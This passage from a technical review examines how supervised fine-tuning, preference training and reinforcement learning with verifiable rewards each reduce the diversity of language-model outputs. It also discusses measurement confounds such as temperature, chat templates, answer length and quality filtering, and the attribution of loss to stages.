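Yang also ran a controlled comparison, training the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base model with GRPO in four configurations and, separately, with SFT. The first two columns below come from 256 answers to each of 1,000 test problems, and the last two come from a test on 3,000 new problems.

| Model | Distinct final answers per problem | Share of the most common answer | Gain in pass@1 | Problems solved in 4,096 attempts, compared with base |
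|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 18.2 | 51% | | |
| SFT | 8.6 | 69% | 12 points | 24 more |
| GRPO | 4.0 to 4.4 | 83% to 85% | 23 points (groups of eight) | 10 to 17 fewer |

GRPO left about half as many distinct answers as SFT, partly because GRPO was more accurate and so gave fewer wrong answers that could differ. But higher accuracy alone would not make GRPO fall behind the base model, as it did from about 200 attempts. The evidence that it fell behind is strong only for the run with groups of eight, and at 4,096 attempts the margin of error for every GRPO run includes zero. SFT's lead is statistically clear throughout.

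GRPO also had a larger training set, with 8,000 problems for 100 updates, whereas SFT trained for three epochs on the 1,405 of those problems that had reference solutions. Dang and colleagues found that pass@k fell during ten epochs of SFT, so SFT might have lost its lead with longer training. Reducing the KL penalty tenfold made little difference to GRPO's effect on success rates, perhaps because even the stronger coefficient was only 0.001.

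### Diversity and training length

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of the loss of diversity to training for too long. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems without a KL penalty. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind levelled off at about 72% after epoch 5, while accuracy on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% during the last 15 epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

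Chen and colleagues' explanation is that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its true success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they can still concentrate the model's answers. Pass@256 can improve only on problems with no success in the group of eight. When the researchers restricted updates to those problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This required changing ordinary GRPO, which doesn't update on groups with no success.

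Chen and colleagues use the same experiments to dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion. During ordinary RLVR, the model became able, mostly early in training, to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

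With a variant of RLVR that gives correct answers less weight, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, which recovered part of the loss from the base model's 80.9%. But it also lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

Token-level entropy usually falls much earlier. *iGRPO* (2026) reports an ordinary GRPO run on a distilled seven-billion-parameter model in which entropy fell from 2.45 to 0.60 nats in the first tenth of training. It reached 0.42 nats 30% of the way through training and then stayed flat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The two runs started at such different levels that only the direction is comparable. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling through the last three quarters of training, so narrowing may continue after entropy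 levels off.

Entropy is also hard to control directly. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that an entropy bonus prevented entropy collapse but made entropy grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps. GRPO had the highest training reward and the lowest entropy.

Too much SFT before RL can make the decline much worse. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), GRPO followed 5.8 epochs of SFT. Between GRPO steps 50 and 200, pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 17.6% and pass@1 from 8.5% to 2.0%. The paper attributes this to the model writing nearly identical answers within each group, so that all received the same reward and GRPO had nothing to learn from.

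### Reasoning paths

Fewer studies measure whether RLVR reduces the number of methods a model uses. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned high probability to the RLVR model's solutions, as if they were among those it was already likely to produce. This is consistent with RLVR narrowing the model's reasoning, but they tested only two problems.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of solutions that training updates strengthen or weaken together. On 500 mathematics problems, solutions that a language model had labelled as using the same method tended to strengthen or weaken together. Huang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made alternative strategies progressively harder to elicit, and accuracy then dropped abruptly late in training. This happened in two model families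 and under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for divergence. Training on several suggested methods per problem, with a term that balances them, avoided the drop.

They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent one strategy from dominating, but the proof assumes that each strategy always earns the same reward. The formula for the best model predicts much less concentration when it is applied to individual solutions. If a reference model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed in 90% and 80% of attempts, the best model at a small β uses the better one about 53% of the time. The collapse that Huang and colleagues observed under a KL penalty is therefore more likely to come from the training process than from its target.

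### Open-ended text

Almost all of this evidence concerns mathematics and programming. Open-ended writing has no simple check, although *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) builds one from rules about the content and style of good reference answers. Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) among five responses per prompt at temperature 1 was 24.0 after this training, compared with 23.7 for the instruction-tuned model. This suggests that the training did not make wording less varied, but Self-BLEU does not measure variety in meaning, and the instruction-tuned model had already been through post-training.

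The same limitation applies to the OLMo lineages, where SFT and DPO came before RLVR and had already removed much of the variety. Khoriaty and colleagues found only a slight drop in variety on open-ended prompts at OLMo 2's RLVR stage, and Karouzos and colleagues found a small recovery at that stage in Olmo 3 Think. A stronger test would give open-ended prompts to models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, as Olmo 3's RL-Zero models did.

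## Checkpoint comparisons in several model families

Most experiments so far concentrate on one stage. A few studies sample from several checkpoints of one model family, using the same prompts and measure throughout, so the diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning can be compared directly with the diversity lost in preference training. These studies reach different conclusions about which stage is responsible, partly because they measure different kinds of diversity.

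### Two kinds of diversity in one series

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a series of models in a controlled setup and measured how each step of a typical post-training pipeline changed diversity. They distinguish token-level prediction diversity, which is variety in the model's next-token probabilities, from output generation diversity, which is variety in the texts it writes. They found that SFT and the reward-based step affect the two kinds differently, so a claim that one stage reduces diversity needs to specify which kind.

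Variety in wording and variety in content can move in opposite directions. Suppose an SFT model writes stories of 100 tokens. One token determines which of four equally likely plots the story follows, ten others are each a choice between two equally likely synonyms, and the rest are fixed. The entropy averages 0.083 nats per token, and the model can write 4,096 different texts. If preference training then makes every story follow the same plot but raises the number of synonym choices to twenty, the average entropy rises to 0.139 nats per token and the number of possible texts to about a million.

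Some later papers cite the study without mentioning that the effect depends on the kind of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite it for the finding that the reward-based step reduces variety in creative tasks, while some work on SFT losses cites it as evidence that SFT reduces variety.

A controlled series can also use the same data at every stage. O'Mahony published one such model on Hugging Face, training the open base model Pythia 6.9B with one epoch of SFT and then one epoch of DPO, both on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The model card describes only this model, so the series in the study may differ. Using one dataset for both stages makes it easier to separate the effects of method and data, although only DPO learns from the rejected answers.

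An early forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compares the token-level entropy of three OpenAI models on a few prompts: a base model (code-davinci-002), a supervised fine-tuned model (text-davinci-002) and an RLHF model (text-davinci-003). The RLHF model did not show the collapse onto the number 97 that an earlier post had reported for one of these prompts. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The post concludes that the evidence for collapse in fine-tuned models is not robust. With so few prompts, the evidence against collapse is not robust either. The comparison also depended on identifying the right base model, which commenters pointed out was not davinci.

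One commenter on the post objected that token entropy can stay similar while texts converge in meaning, and suggested comparing embeddings instead. The author replied that the post was not meant to refute reports of mode collapse.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps as a model writes. They find that it shrinks with alignment tuning and often as a text goes on. A checkpoint that writes longer answers can therefore have a lower average branching factor without being narrower at any given position. "Alignment tuning" commonly covers both SFT and preference training, so this kind of comparison does not separate their effects.

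### Predicting each answer from the others

The score $D = C \times a_n$, which Khoriaty and colleagues applied to OLMo 2 7B, depends on how well a separate scoring model predicts the answers. For each prompt, they put a checkpoint's ten answers into a single text, labelled "Response A", "Response B" and so on, and run the scoring model over it once. The scoring model gives every token a probability based on everything before it. With $\theta$ for the scoring model, $p$ for the prompt and $\|r_k\|$ for the length of answer $k$ in bytes, the surprise per byte of that answer is

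$$a_k = \frac{-\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})}{\|r_k\|}$$

Khoriaty and colleagues average this curve over 25 random orderings and take its last point, $a_n$. The plausibility factor is

$$C = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the surprise per byte of answer $i$ when the scoring model has seen only the prompt. They use a base model for scoring because post-training would have shaped another model's expectations in the same way as the outputs they want to measure.

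They first tried the score on sets of ten answers with a known structure:

| Ten answers | Surprise of first answer (bits per byte) | Surprise of tenth answer | C | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Coherent texts of several kinds (recipe, poem, code) | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Scrambled texts of several kinds | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
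| A mixture of coherent and incoherent texts | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Varied texts scored twice as high as paraphrases, as intended, and random characters scored lowest. But scrambled texts scored higher than coherent ones, and the mixture scored highest. The factor $C$ therefore removes pure noise but not partial incoherence. Of the four OLMo 2 checkpoints, the base model is the most likely to write such a mixture, and it received its prompts without a chat template. Some of the drop at SFT may reflect more coherent answers rather than less varied ones.

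The next table gives each drop as a share of the base model's score and as an effect size, which is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops across prompts.

| Stage | Drop, AlpacaEval prompts | Effect size | Drop, NoveltyBench prompts | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31% | 1.6 | 23% | 1.2 |
| DPO | 9% | 0.7 | 12% | 1.0 |
| RL with checkable rewards | 1% | 0.2 | 2% | 0.4 |

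The effect size also resolves an inconsistency between the paper's text and its p-value for DPO on AlpacaEval. An average drop of 0.675 standard deviations over 150 prompts is about eight standard errors from zero, so the p-value is probably a misprint. The evidence for the drop at the last stage is weaker, because Khoriaty and colleagues made no prediction about it and did not correct that test for multiple comparisons.

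DPO accounts for about 22% of the total drop on AlpacaEval and 32% on NoveltyBench, whose prompts invite varied answers. The larger share on NoveltyBench is consistent with the story-writing results in *Mind the Gap*, but it is based on only 39 prompts.

The percentages do not translate into numbers of distinct answers. If reading the other answers did not help the scoring model predict an answer, $a_n$ would equal the average surprise $h$ of a single answer, and the score would be $h \cdot 2^{-h}$, which is at most 0.53. The base model's 0.481 is already close to that maximum. The score can also fall without any repetition. Ten unrelated answers in plain prose, at 0.5 bits per byte each, would score 0.35, close to the SFT model's 0.329 on AlpacaEval.

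Two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Khoriaty and colleagues report that, on AlpacaEval, the surprise curve of every later checkpoint lies below the base model's from the second answer onwards. They do not claim this for the first answer, where a difference in predictability alone would already appear. Their score also agrees, prompt by prompt, with EAD and Sentence-BERT measures, which compare the answers with one another.

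Khoriaty and colleagues applied a length limit that removed 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts, mainly because the SFT model answered them briefly. Ten samples can most easily be identical when the answers are brief, so the remaining prompts may understate the loss of diversity at SFT. When the researchers scored all 300 prompts without cutting the answers, the score still fell at every stage.

The score is less accurate than the best embedding measure. On the human-written sets that Tevet and Berant collected, Sentence-BERT separated high from low diversity better on all nine tasks, by 3.7% to 21%. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on those sets, but they fixed it before scoring the OLMo 2 answers, so they did not select it to produce a drop at SFT. They released the answers, so others can test the result with another measure.

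### Aligned models and their relatives

Many comparisons pair an aligned model with a related model that has had less post-training. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five such pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. The aligned models had learned from human preferences (RLHF) or AI preferences (RLAIF).

| Less aligned model | Aligned model | Does the pair isolate a stage? |
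|---|---|---|
| Openchat | Starling | Nearly: Starling continues from Openchat, which had already had some reinforcement learning |
| Tulu | Tulu-DPO | Nearly: the main difference is DPO |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | No: they share a base model, but not their SFT |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | No, for the same reason |
| Llama 2 (base) | Llama-Chat | No: Llama-Chat has had both SFT and RLHF |

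Murthy and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can stand in for a population of people with different ideas. In their first task, each model named the colour it most associated with a word, for 199 words. It answered twice for each of 150 simulated people. The researchers simulated different people by raising the temperature or by putting different text, such as a description of a person, before the question. For each word they computed

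$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of simulated people, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the distance between one person's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the average distance between different people's colours. Real people scored 15.82 on average, and every model scored far lower. In a regression over the models, alignment lowered the score by about 0.5, a statistically significant but small effect on this scale.

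The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of each word. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered the probability for simulated people by 0.079.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the loss occurs at preference training. Murthy and colleagues left Llama 2 out of both tasks, and Tulu out of the colour task, because too many of the models' answers were invalid. In the colour task, that leaves Openchat and Starling as the only pair that comes close to isolating one stage. The regressions estimate a single effect of alignment across all the models, and in the Mistral and Gemma pairs that effect includes differences in SFT. The Gemma pair was also an exception to the general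 pattern in both tasks, at least in some settings.

The scores also do not measure how much repeated answers vary. In the similarity task, two simulated people agreed about as often as two real people, or less often, so the models' answers varied at least as much as human ones. But the simulated people did not fall into groups that consistently shared a view. An aligned model could lose more of this group structure without giving less varied answers to a single question.

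### Which study blames which stage

Karouzos and colleagues observe that earlier work attributes the collapse to DPO in story writing, to the reward-based step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. In their own study of Olmo 3, they found the largest losses of diversity at SFT. No two studies in the table use the same task, measure and training data. Even *Mind the Gap* and the study by Khoriaty and colleagues, which both include OLMo 2 7B, differ in prompts and measure.

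| Study | Stage blamed | Task | Measure | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | RLHF, compared with SFT | Summarization | EAD and semantic diversity | Reddit posts with their authors' summaries, and human comparisons |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Reward-based step, as Karouzos and colleagues cite it | Creative tasks | Token-level and output diversity | One controlled fine-tuning series |
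| Murthy and colleagues | RLHF and RLAIF | Word colours and similarity judgments | Differences between simulated people | Different for each pair of models |
| *Mind the Gap* | DPO | Story writing | Mainly recall and MAUVE against human stories | OLMo and OLMo 2 post-training data |
| Dang and colleagues | SFT, with no recovery in later reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Pass@k | 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems |
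| Khoriaty and colleagues | Mostly SFT, then DPO | General instructions and open-ended prompts | Surprise of each answer given the others | OLMo 2 post-training data |
| Karouzos and colleagues | SFT, by an amount that varies with the data | Fifteen tasks | Semantic diversity | Olmo 3 data, from two teachers (Think) or many sources (Instruct) |
| Yue and colleagues | RL with checkable rewards | Mathematics, programming and visual problems | Pass@k | Problems with checkable answers |

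## Measurement choices that change the answer

Comparing checkpoints requires choosing sampling settings, a prompt format, a diversity measure, and a way to treat long or incorrect answers. Each choice can change how much diversity a stage appears to remove. These choices probably cause some of the disagreement between published studies.

### Sampling temperature

Temperatures below 1 favour the tokens that are already most likely. Researchers can use one temperature for every checkpoint or the one that developers recommend for each, and either choice affects the comparison.

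A shared temperature affects varied and narrow models differently. Take the base model from the earlier two-teacher example, which spreads its probability over four approaches, and a narrow model that matches the first teacher and uses one approach 90% of the time. If the choice of approach is a single draw, the effective numbers of approaches are:

| Temperature | Base model | Narrow model | Narrow model as a share of base |
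|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 35% |

At the lower temperature, the stage between these two models appears to have removed more diversity.

Sampling models at their recommended temperatures can also change how much narrowing is attributed to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 checkpoint at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. When they resampled the base model at its recommended settings, its average semantic diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.37. Using that score and leaving the later Instruct checkpoints at 0.6 would have increased the drop at SFT from 0.13 to 0.18, while the drop at DPO stayed at 0.07. SFT's share of the two drops would have risen from about 65% to 72%.

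The change is modest and leaves the order of the stages the same. It also reflects differences in both temperature and top-p, because the recommended settings use a top-p of 0.7 instead of 0.95, which limits sampling to a smaller set of likely tokens. This is probably why the base model was less diverse at temperature 1.0 than at 0.6 on one set of news summaries.

A better design samples each checkpoint at several temperatures and compares diversity at equal quality. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* varies the temperature for three Llama 3.1 models writing programs. The base model looks the most diverse by embedding distance, but very few of its programs run.

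### Bare prompts and chat templates

A chat template wraps a prompt in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. SFT usually teaches the model this format, so researchers often give the base model a bare prompt and later checkpoints a templated one. The narrowing measured at SFT then includes any effect of the template. The comparison of OLMo 2 checkpoints by Khoriaty and colleagues has this problem at SFT but not at DPO or reinforcement learning, because the last three checkpoints all used a template.

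Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the effect of the template alone. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with the full template and with only the instruction. For tasks scored by semantic diversity, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts at temperature 1. The table shows two of their nine tasks, answering everyday questions and completing short stories.

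| Semantic diversity | Questions, template | Questions, bare | Stories, template | Stories, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The bare prompt, without the template, gave more diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On stories, it roughly doubled the diversity score for three of the five models, a difference as large as many of the losses that other studies attribute to a training stage. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with plain "user" and "assistant" labels, recovered only part of the difference.

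Prompting a fine-tuned model without its chat template may remove some of the effects of SFT. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three epochs on templated data. The tuned model solved 39% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with the template and 24% without it, close to the base model's 26%. Its semantic diversity on a set of story prompts was 0.42 with the template and 0.55 without. Comparing checkpoints only on prompts without the template could therefore hide a loss of diversity that users of the chat model would encounter.

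The format of the training data also matters. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on instructions without a template and prompted it without one. Its outputs were more diverse than the templated model's on eight of nine tasks, and it solved 44% of the GSM8K problems. Fine-tuning on those answers therefore didn't have to cause the narrowing seen in the templated model.

The base model's prompt matters just as much. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. They gave the base model a prompt with three worked examples, which made it answer more like an assistant without further training. They drew five answers per question and measured how many word stems each pair of answers shared.

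| Word overlap (higher = less diverse) | Contested questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare prompt | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Base model, three worked examples | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chat model | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Adding examples to the base model's prompt accounts for about a third of the increase in overlap on contested questions and more than half on open-ended ones. The examples may restrict the answers, so neither the prompt with them nor the one without them shows the base model's true diversity. Researchers can score the base model with and without examples, and at least one tuned checkpoint with and without its template. If diversity drops most at the same stage in every combination, the format does not explain the result.

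### Answer length

On the contested questions, answers averaged 37 words from Llama 2's base model and 412 from its chat model. Length alone can raise word overlap. If two answers each draw word stems at random from the same set of 500, their expected overlap is about 0.03 with 30 different stems per answer and 0.25 with 200. Real words are not equally likely, but longer answers still tend to overlap more.

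Length can't explain every difference, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in the same test averaged only 98 words but had an overlap of 0.45. Karouzos and colleagues found that average length did not predict semantic diversity across their fifteen tasks. Answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) both averaged about 140 words, but their diversity scores were 0.13 and 0.26. This comparison is between tasks, so it does not rule out an effect of length when one checkpoint gives longer answers than another to the same questions.

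Cutting all answers to the same length removes the length difference but introduces another bias, because very short answers either determine the cut-off or have to be excluded. Khoriaty and colleagues lost over a third of their prompts this way. Tasks with naturally short outputs, such as summarization, avoid much of the problem. For other tasks, researchers can report scores for both full and shortened answers.

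Longer answers can also contain some of the variety that shorter ones spread across several samples. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 classify answers to the contested questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. Five base-model answers might split three to two, while five chat answers all describe the same two positions. Per-input diversity would then be lower for the chat model, even though each of its answers covers more views.

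### Wrong and unhelpful answers

Bad answers score well on diversity measures as long as they differ from one another. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend scoring semantic diversity only for texts that meet a basic standard of quality.

Lake and colleagues tested whether the diversity that Llama 2 lost was useful. For each chat answer, they drew five base-model answers and asked GPT-4 how helpful each was and how much of its information the chat answer covered. Base-model answers with information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that alignment mostly removes poor content and combines the rest into longer answers. They measured only the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, so the result does not show which stage removed the poor content. It also depends on GPT-4's judgment of helpfulness and coverage.

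Filtering by quality can change which model looks more diverse. For example, Model A gives sixteen answers to a problem. Eight are wrong, each in a different way, and eight are correct, using four methods twice each. Model B gives sixteen correct answers using five methods, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. Suppose answers that use the same method are identical and all others have nothing in common.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
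|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, all answers | 11.3 | 3.2 |
| Vendi score, correct answers only | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Distinct correct answers, out of 16 samples | 4 | 5 |

If model A were an SFT checkpoint and model B the same model after reinforcement learning, the first row would suggest that reinforcement learning removed 72% of the diversity. Excluding wrong answers reduces the loss to 20%. Counting distinct correct answers turns it into a gain, because all of model B's samples are correct, which makes up for its repetition. In the last two rows, the Vendi score of the correct answers measures how evenly a model spreads them over its methods, while the count measures how many useful alternatives a user gets from sixteen attempts.

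*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* applies a count of this kind to real models. It uses 108 programming prompts that specify a function's input but not its purpose, so many programs are acceptable. A program is valid if it runs without error on every test input and returns a value. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on every test. The paper's effective semantic diversity is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of samples. For 100 story prompts, a language model judges quality and similarity.

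The paper compares base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The preference-tuned models had more effective diversity than the SFT models, even though they repeated their good answers more, like model B in the example. They often scored lower than the SFT models on diversity measures that ignore quality.

This evidence has two weaknesses. In the Llama 2 family, the SFT and DPO models come from the Tulu project and the reinforcement learning model from Meta, so that comparison mixes differences in recipe with differences in stage. The paper also uses a second, pairwise version of its measure, which treats a valid and an invalid program as completely different. On that version, model A would score 0.73 and model B 0.61, so the ranking would not reverse. A model that writes the same valid program half the time and fails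 otherwise would score 0.53, while one that always writes that program would score 0.

Filtering out incorrect answers matters much more on some tasks than others. In the Olmo 3 models, the share of the diversity loss that remained among correct answers ranged from under 10% on HumanEval to 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

### Wording, meaning and logic

Measures can disagree about the stage even when the answers and settings are identical. Karouzos and colleagues scored the Olmo 3 Instruct lineage on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles with several measures:

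| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL with checkable rewards | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 | DPO |
| NLI diversity | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 | SFT |
| EAD (wording) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | RL, the only drop |

The stage that appears to narrow the outputs depends on the measure. After SFT, summaries of the same article entailed one another more often, but their embeddings remained fairly spread out. DPO then made the embeddings more similar but the wording more varied. The results are more consistent across measures on other tasks. On XSum, a set of very short news summaries, semantic and NLI diversity both fell most at DPO.

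The base model's low EAD may have little to do with similarity between its answers. EAD counts distinct n-grams over the whole set of answers, so a model that repeats itself within one answer also scores low. Base models often do this, particularly at low temperatures. EAD could therefore rise at SFT because the model stopped repeating itself within answers, even if the answers became no more different from one another.

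Measures of program diversity can disagree too. Among correct HumanEval programs from the Instruct lineage, DPO lowered diversity from 0.17 to 0.11 on a code-embedding measure but raised it from 0.59 to 0.67 on a measure that compares syntax trees. Filtering by quality therefore does not settle which measure to use. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, preference tuning was associated with less variety in the wording and syntax of programs but no less variety in what the programs did.

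Token-level entropy also depends on the prompt format. Yun and colleagues measured it over the first 50 tokens of answers to 128 instructions and found it consistently lower with a chat template. If a base model is tested without a template and an SFT checkpoint with one, the drop in entropy can therefore reflect both training and format.

The measure should depend on how the outputs will be used. Someone who wants different story ideas needs to measure how much the outputs differ in meaning, while someone who wants many working solutions needs to count the distinct correct ones. Choosing the main measure before seeing the scores keeps researchers from picking the one that supports the stage they already suspect.

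### What a comparison should report

Readers can judge a claim about which stage narrows outputs only if the researchers report:

- the temperature, top-p and number of samples for every checkpoint, with a second temperature for at least the base model;
- the exact prompt format for each checkpoint, and scores for at least one tuned checkpoint in the base model's format;
- the average answer length at each stage, any cut-off, and how many prompts the cut-off removed;
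- the share of acceptable answers at each stage, with diversity scores for all answers and for the acceptable ones;
- at least one measure of wording and one of meaning, including the name of the embedding model.

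## How data, stage order and missing baselines mislead attribution

Researchers can measure diversity correctly at every checkpoint and still blame the wrong stage. A drop between two checkpoints shows when a model lost diversity, but the cause could be the training method, the training data or an effect of an earlier stage.

### Method and data change together

Each post-training stage uses its own dataset, so two consecutive checkpoints differ in both method and data. A loss of output diversity at SFT may therefore come from the example answers, as in the earlier two-teacher example.

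The Olmo 3 lineages use the same sequence of methods with different data, but they differ in more than the number of data sources. Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, and its data left out the reasoning traces and included examples of function calls. For DPO, both lineages used the same pool of prompts, but Instruct's data also had multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Any of these differences could have affected diversity. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity not to distil from only one or two teachers. The advice is sensible, but their comparison did not vary the number of teachers on its own, and they leave direct tests of data composition to future work.

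Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when a model narrows but not how narrow it ends up, because Think and Instruct finished with similar shares of the base model's semantic diversity (38% and 34%). However, Instruct passed through Think's SFT checkpoint, and both lineages finished with the same kind of reinforcement learning. This shared history could explain why they ended up so close.

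They also suggest that removing the KL penalty, "as in RL-Zero", may help keep more diversity. But the reinforcement learning stage in Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either. A more likely reason RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity is that it skipped SFT and DPO.

### What earlier stages left

A stage can remove only the diversity that earlier stages left. Suppose three stages each halve the diversity they receive. They remove 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the base model's diversity, so the first appears four times as harmful as the last.

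Karouzos and colleagues report each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over fifteen tasks. The last column below shows each effect recalculated as a share of the diversity present when the stage began.

| Stage | Before (base = 100) | After | Change in points | Change as a share of what was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, SFT | 100 | 38 | −62 | −62% |
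| Think, DPO | 38 | 34 | −4 | −11% |
| Think, RL | 34 | 38 | +4 | +12% |
| Instruct, SFT | 100 | 62 | −38 | −38% |
| Instruct, DPO | 62 | 39 | −23 | −37% |
| Instruct, RL | 39 | 34 | −5 | −13% |
| RL-Zero, RL only | 100 | 93 | −7 | −7% |

In Instruct, SFT appears to reduce diversity much more than DPO when the loss is measured in points, but each stage removed almost the same share of the diversity that remained when it began. Losses in points add up to the total loss, so they are suited to finding where diversity was lost, while shares are suited to judging how strongly a stage narrows the model it receives.

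Think had less diversity left for DPO to remove, but this explains only part of why DPO removed less from Think than from Instruct. DPO's effect was almost six times as large in Instruct as in Think when measured in points, and still three and a half times as large when measured as a share of the starting level. The different preference data may explain some of the remaining gap, whose size depends on the scale. If diversity could not fall below 30 points, for example, DPO would have removed half of the removable diversity in Think and 72% in Instruct.

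The row for Instruct's SFT compares the SFT checkpoint with the base model, but training started from Think's SFT checkpoint, at 38 points. Instruct's SFT therefore raised diversity by 24 points, or 63%, from its actual starting point, although it counts as a loss of 38 points when compared with the base model.

Reinforcement learning lowered diversity by 7 points when it came first, in RL-Zero, and raised it by 4 when it came last, in Think. RL-Zero's figure is an average over six models with different rewards. The model trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those trained on programming rewards kept 88%. RL-Zero's small loss may also partly reflect how little its training achieved, since its variants solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, around the base model's 56%, compared with 93% for Think.

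The averages also hide differences between tasks. Instruct's reinforcement learning removed 5 points on average but 37 on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues think the reward concentrated the model on one dominant correct strategy there.

### Averaging over every order

The changes in output diversity between successive checkpoints add up to the total loss, but each stage's share could differ if the stages ran in a different order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting. When analysts explain the gap between two forecasts by changing the inputs one at a time, the effects add up to the full gap in any order, but each input's share depends on the order.

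The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, removes this dependence on stage order. A stage's share is the average change in the result when that stage is added to the ones before it, taken over every possible order. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which uses the method to explain shifts in data, lists its advantages. The shares add up to the total, and a stage that never changes anything gets a share of zero.

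Three stages can come in six orders. Write $v$ for the diversity after a set of stages, with S for SFT, D for DPO and R for reinforcement learning. DPO's Shapley value is then

$$\phi_D = \tfrac13\big[v(D)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(SD)-v(S)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(DR)-v(R)\big]+\tfrac13\big[v(SDR)-v(SR)\big]$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the base model's diversity. The Olmo 3 checkpoints supply only the second bracket, which has a sixth of the weight. The others need models that nobody has released: one with DPO only, one with DPO and then reinforcement learning, and one with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

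The missing models matter a great deal. The table below fills the gaps for the Think lineage with two sets of invented scores, both consistent with every published average for that lineage and RL-Zero.

| | DPO alone narrows little | DPO alone narrows a lot |
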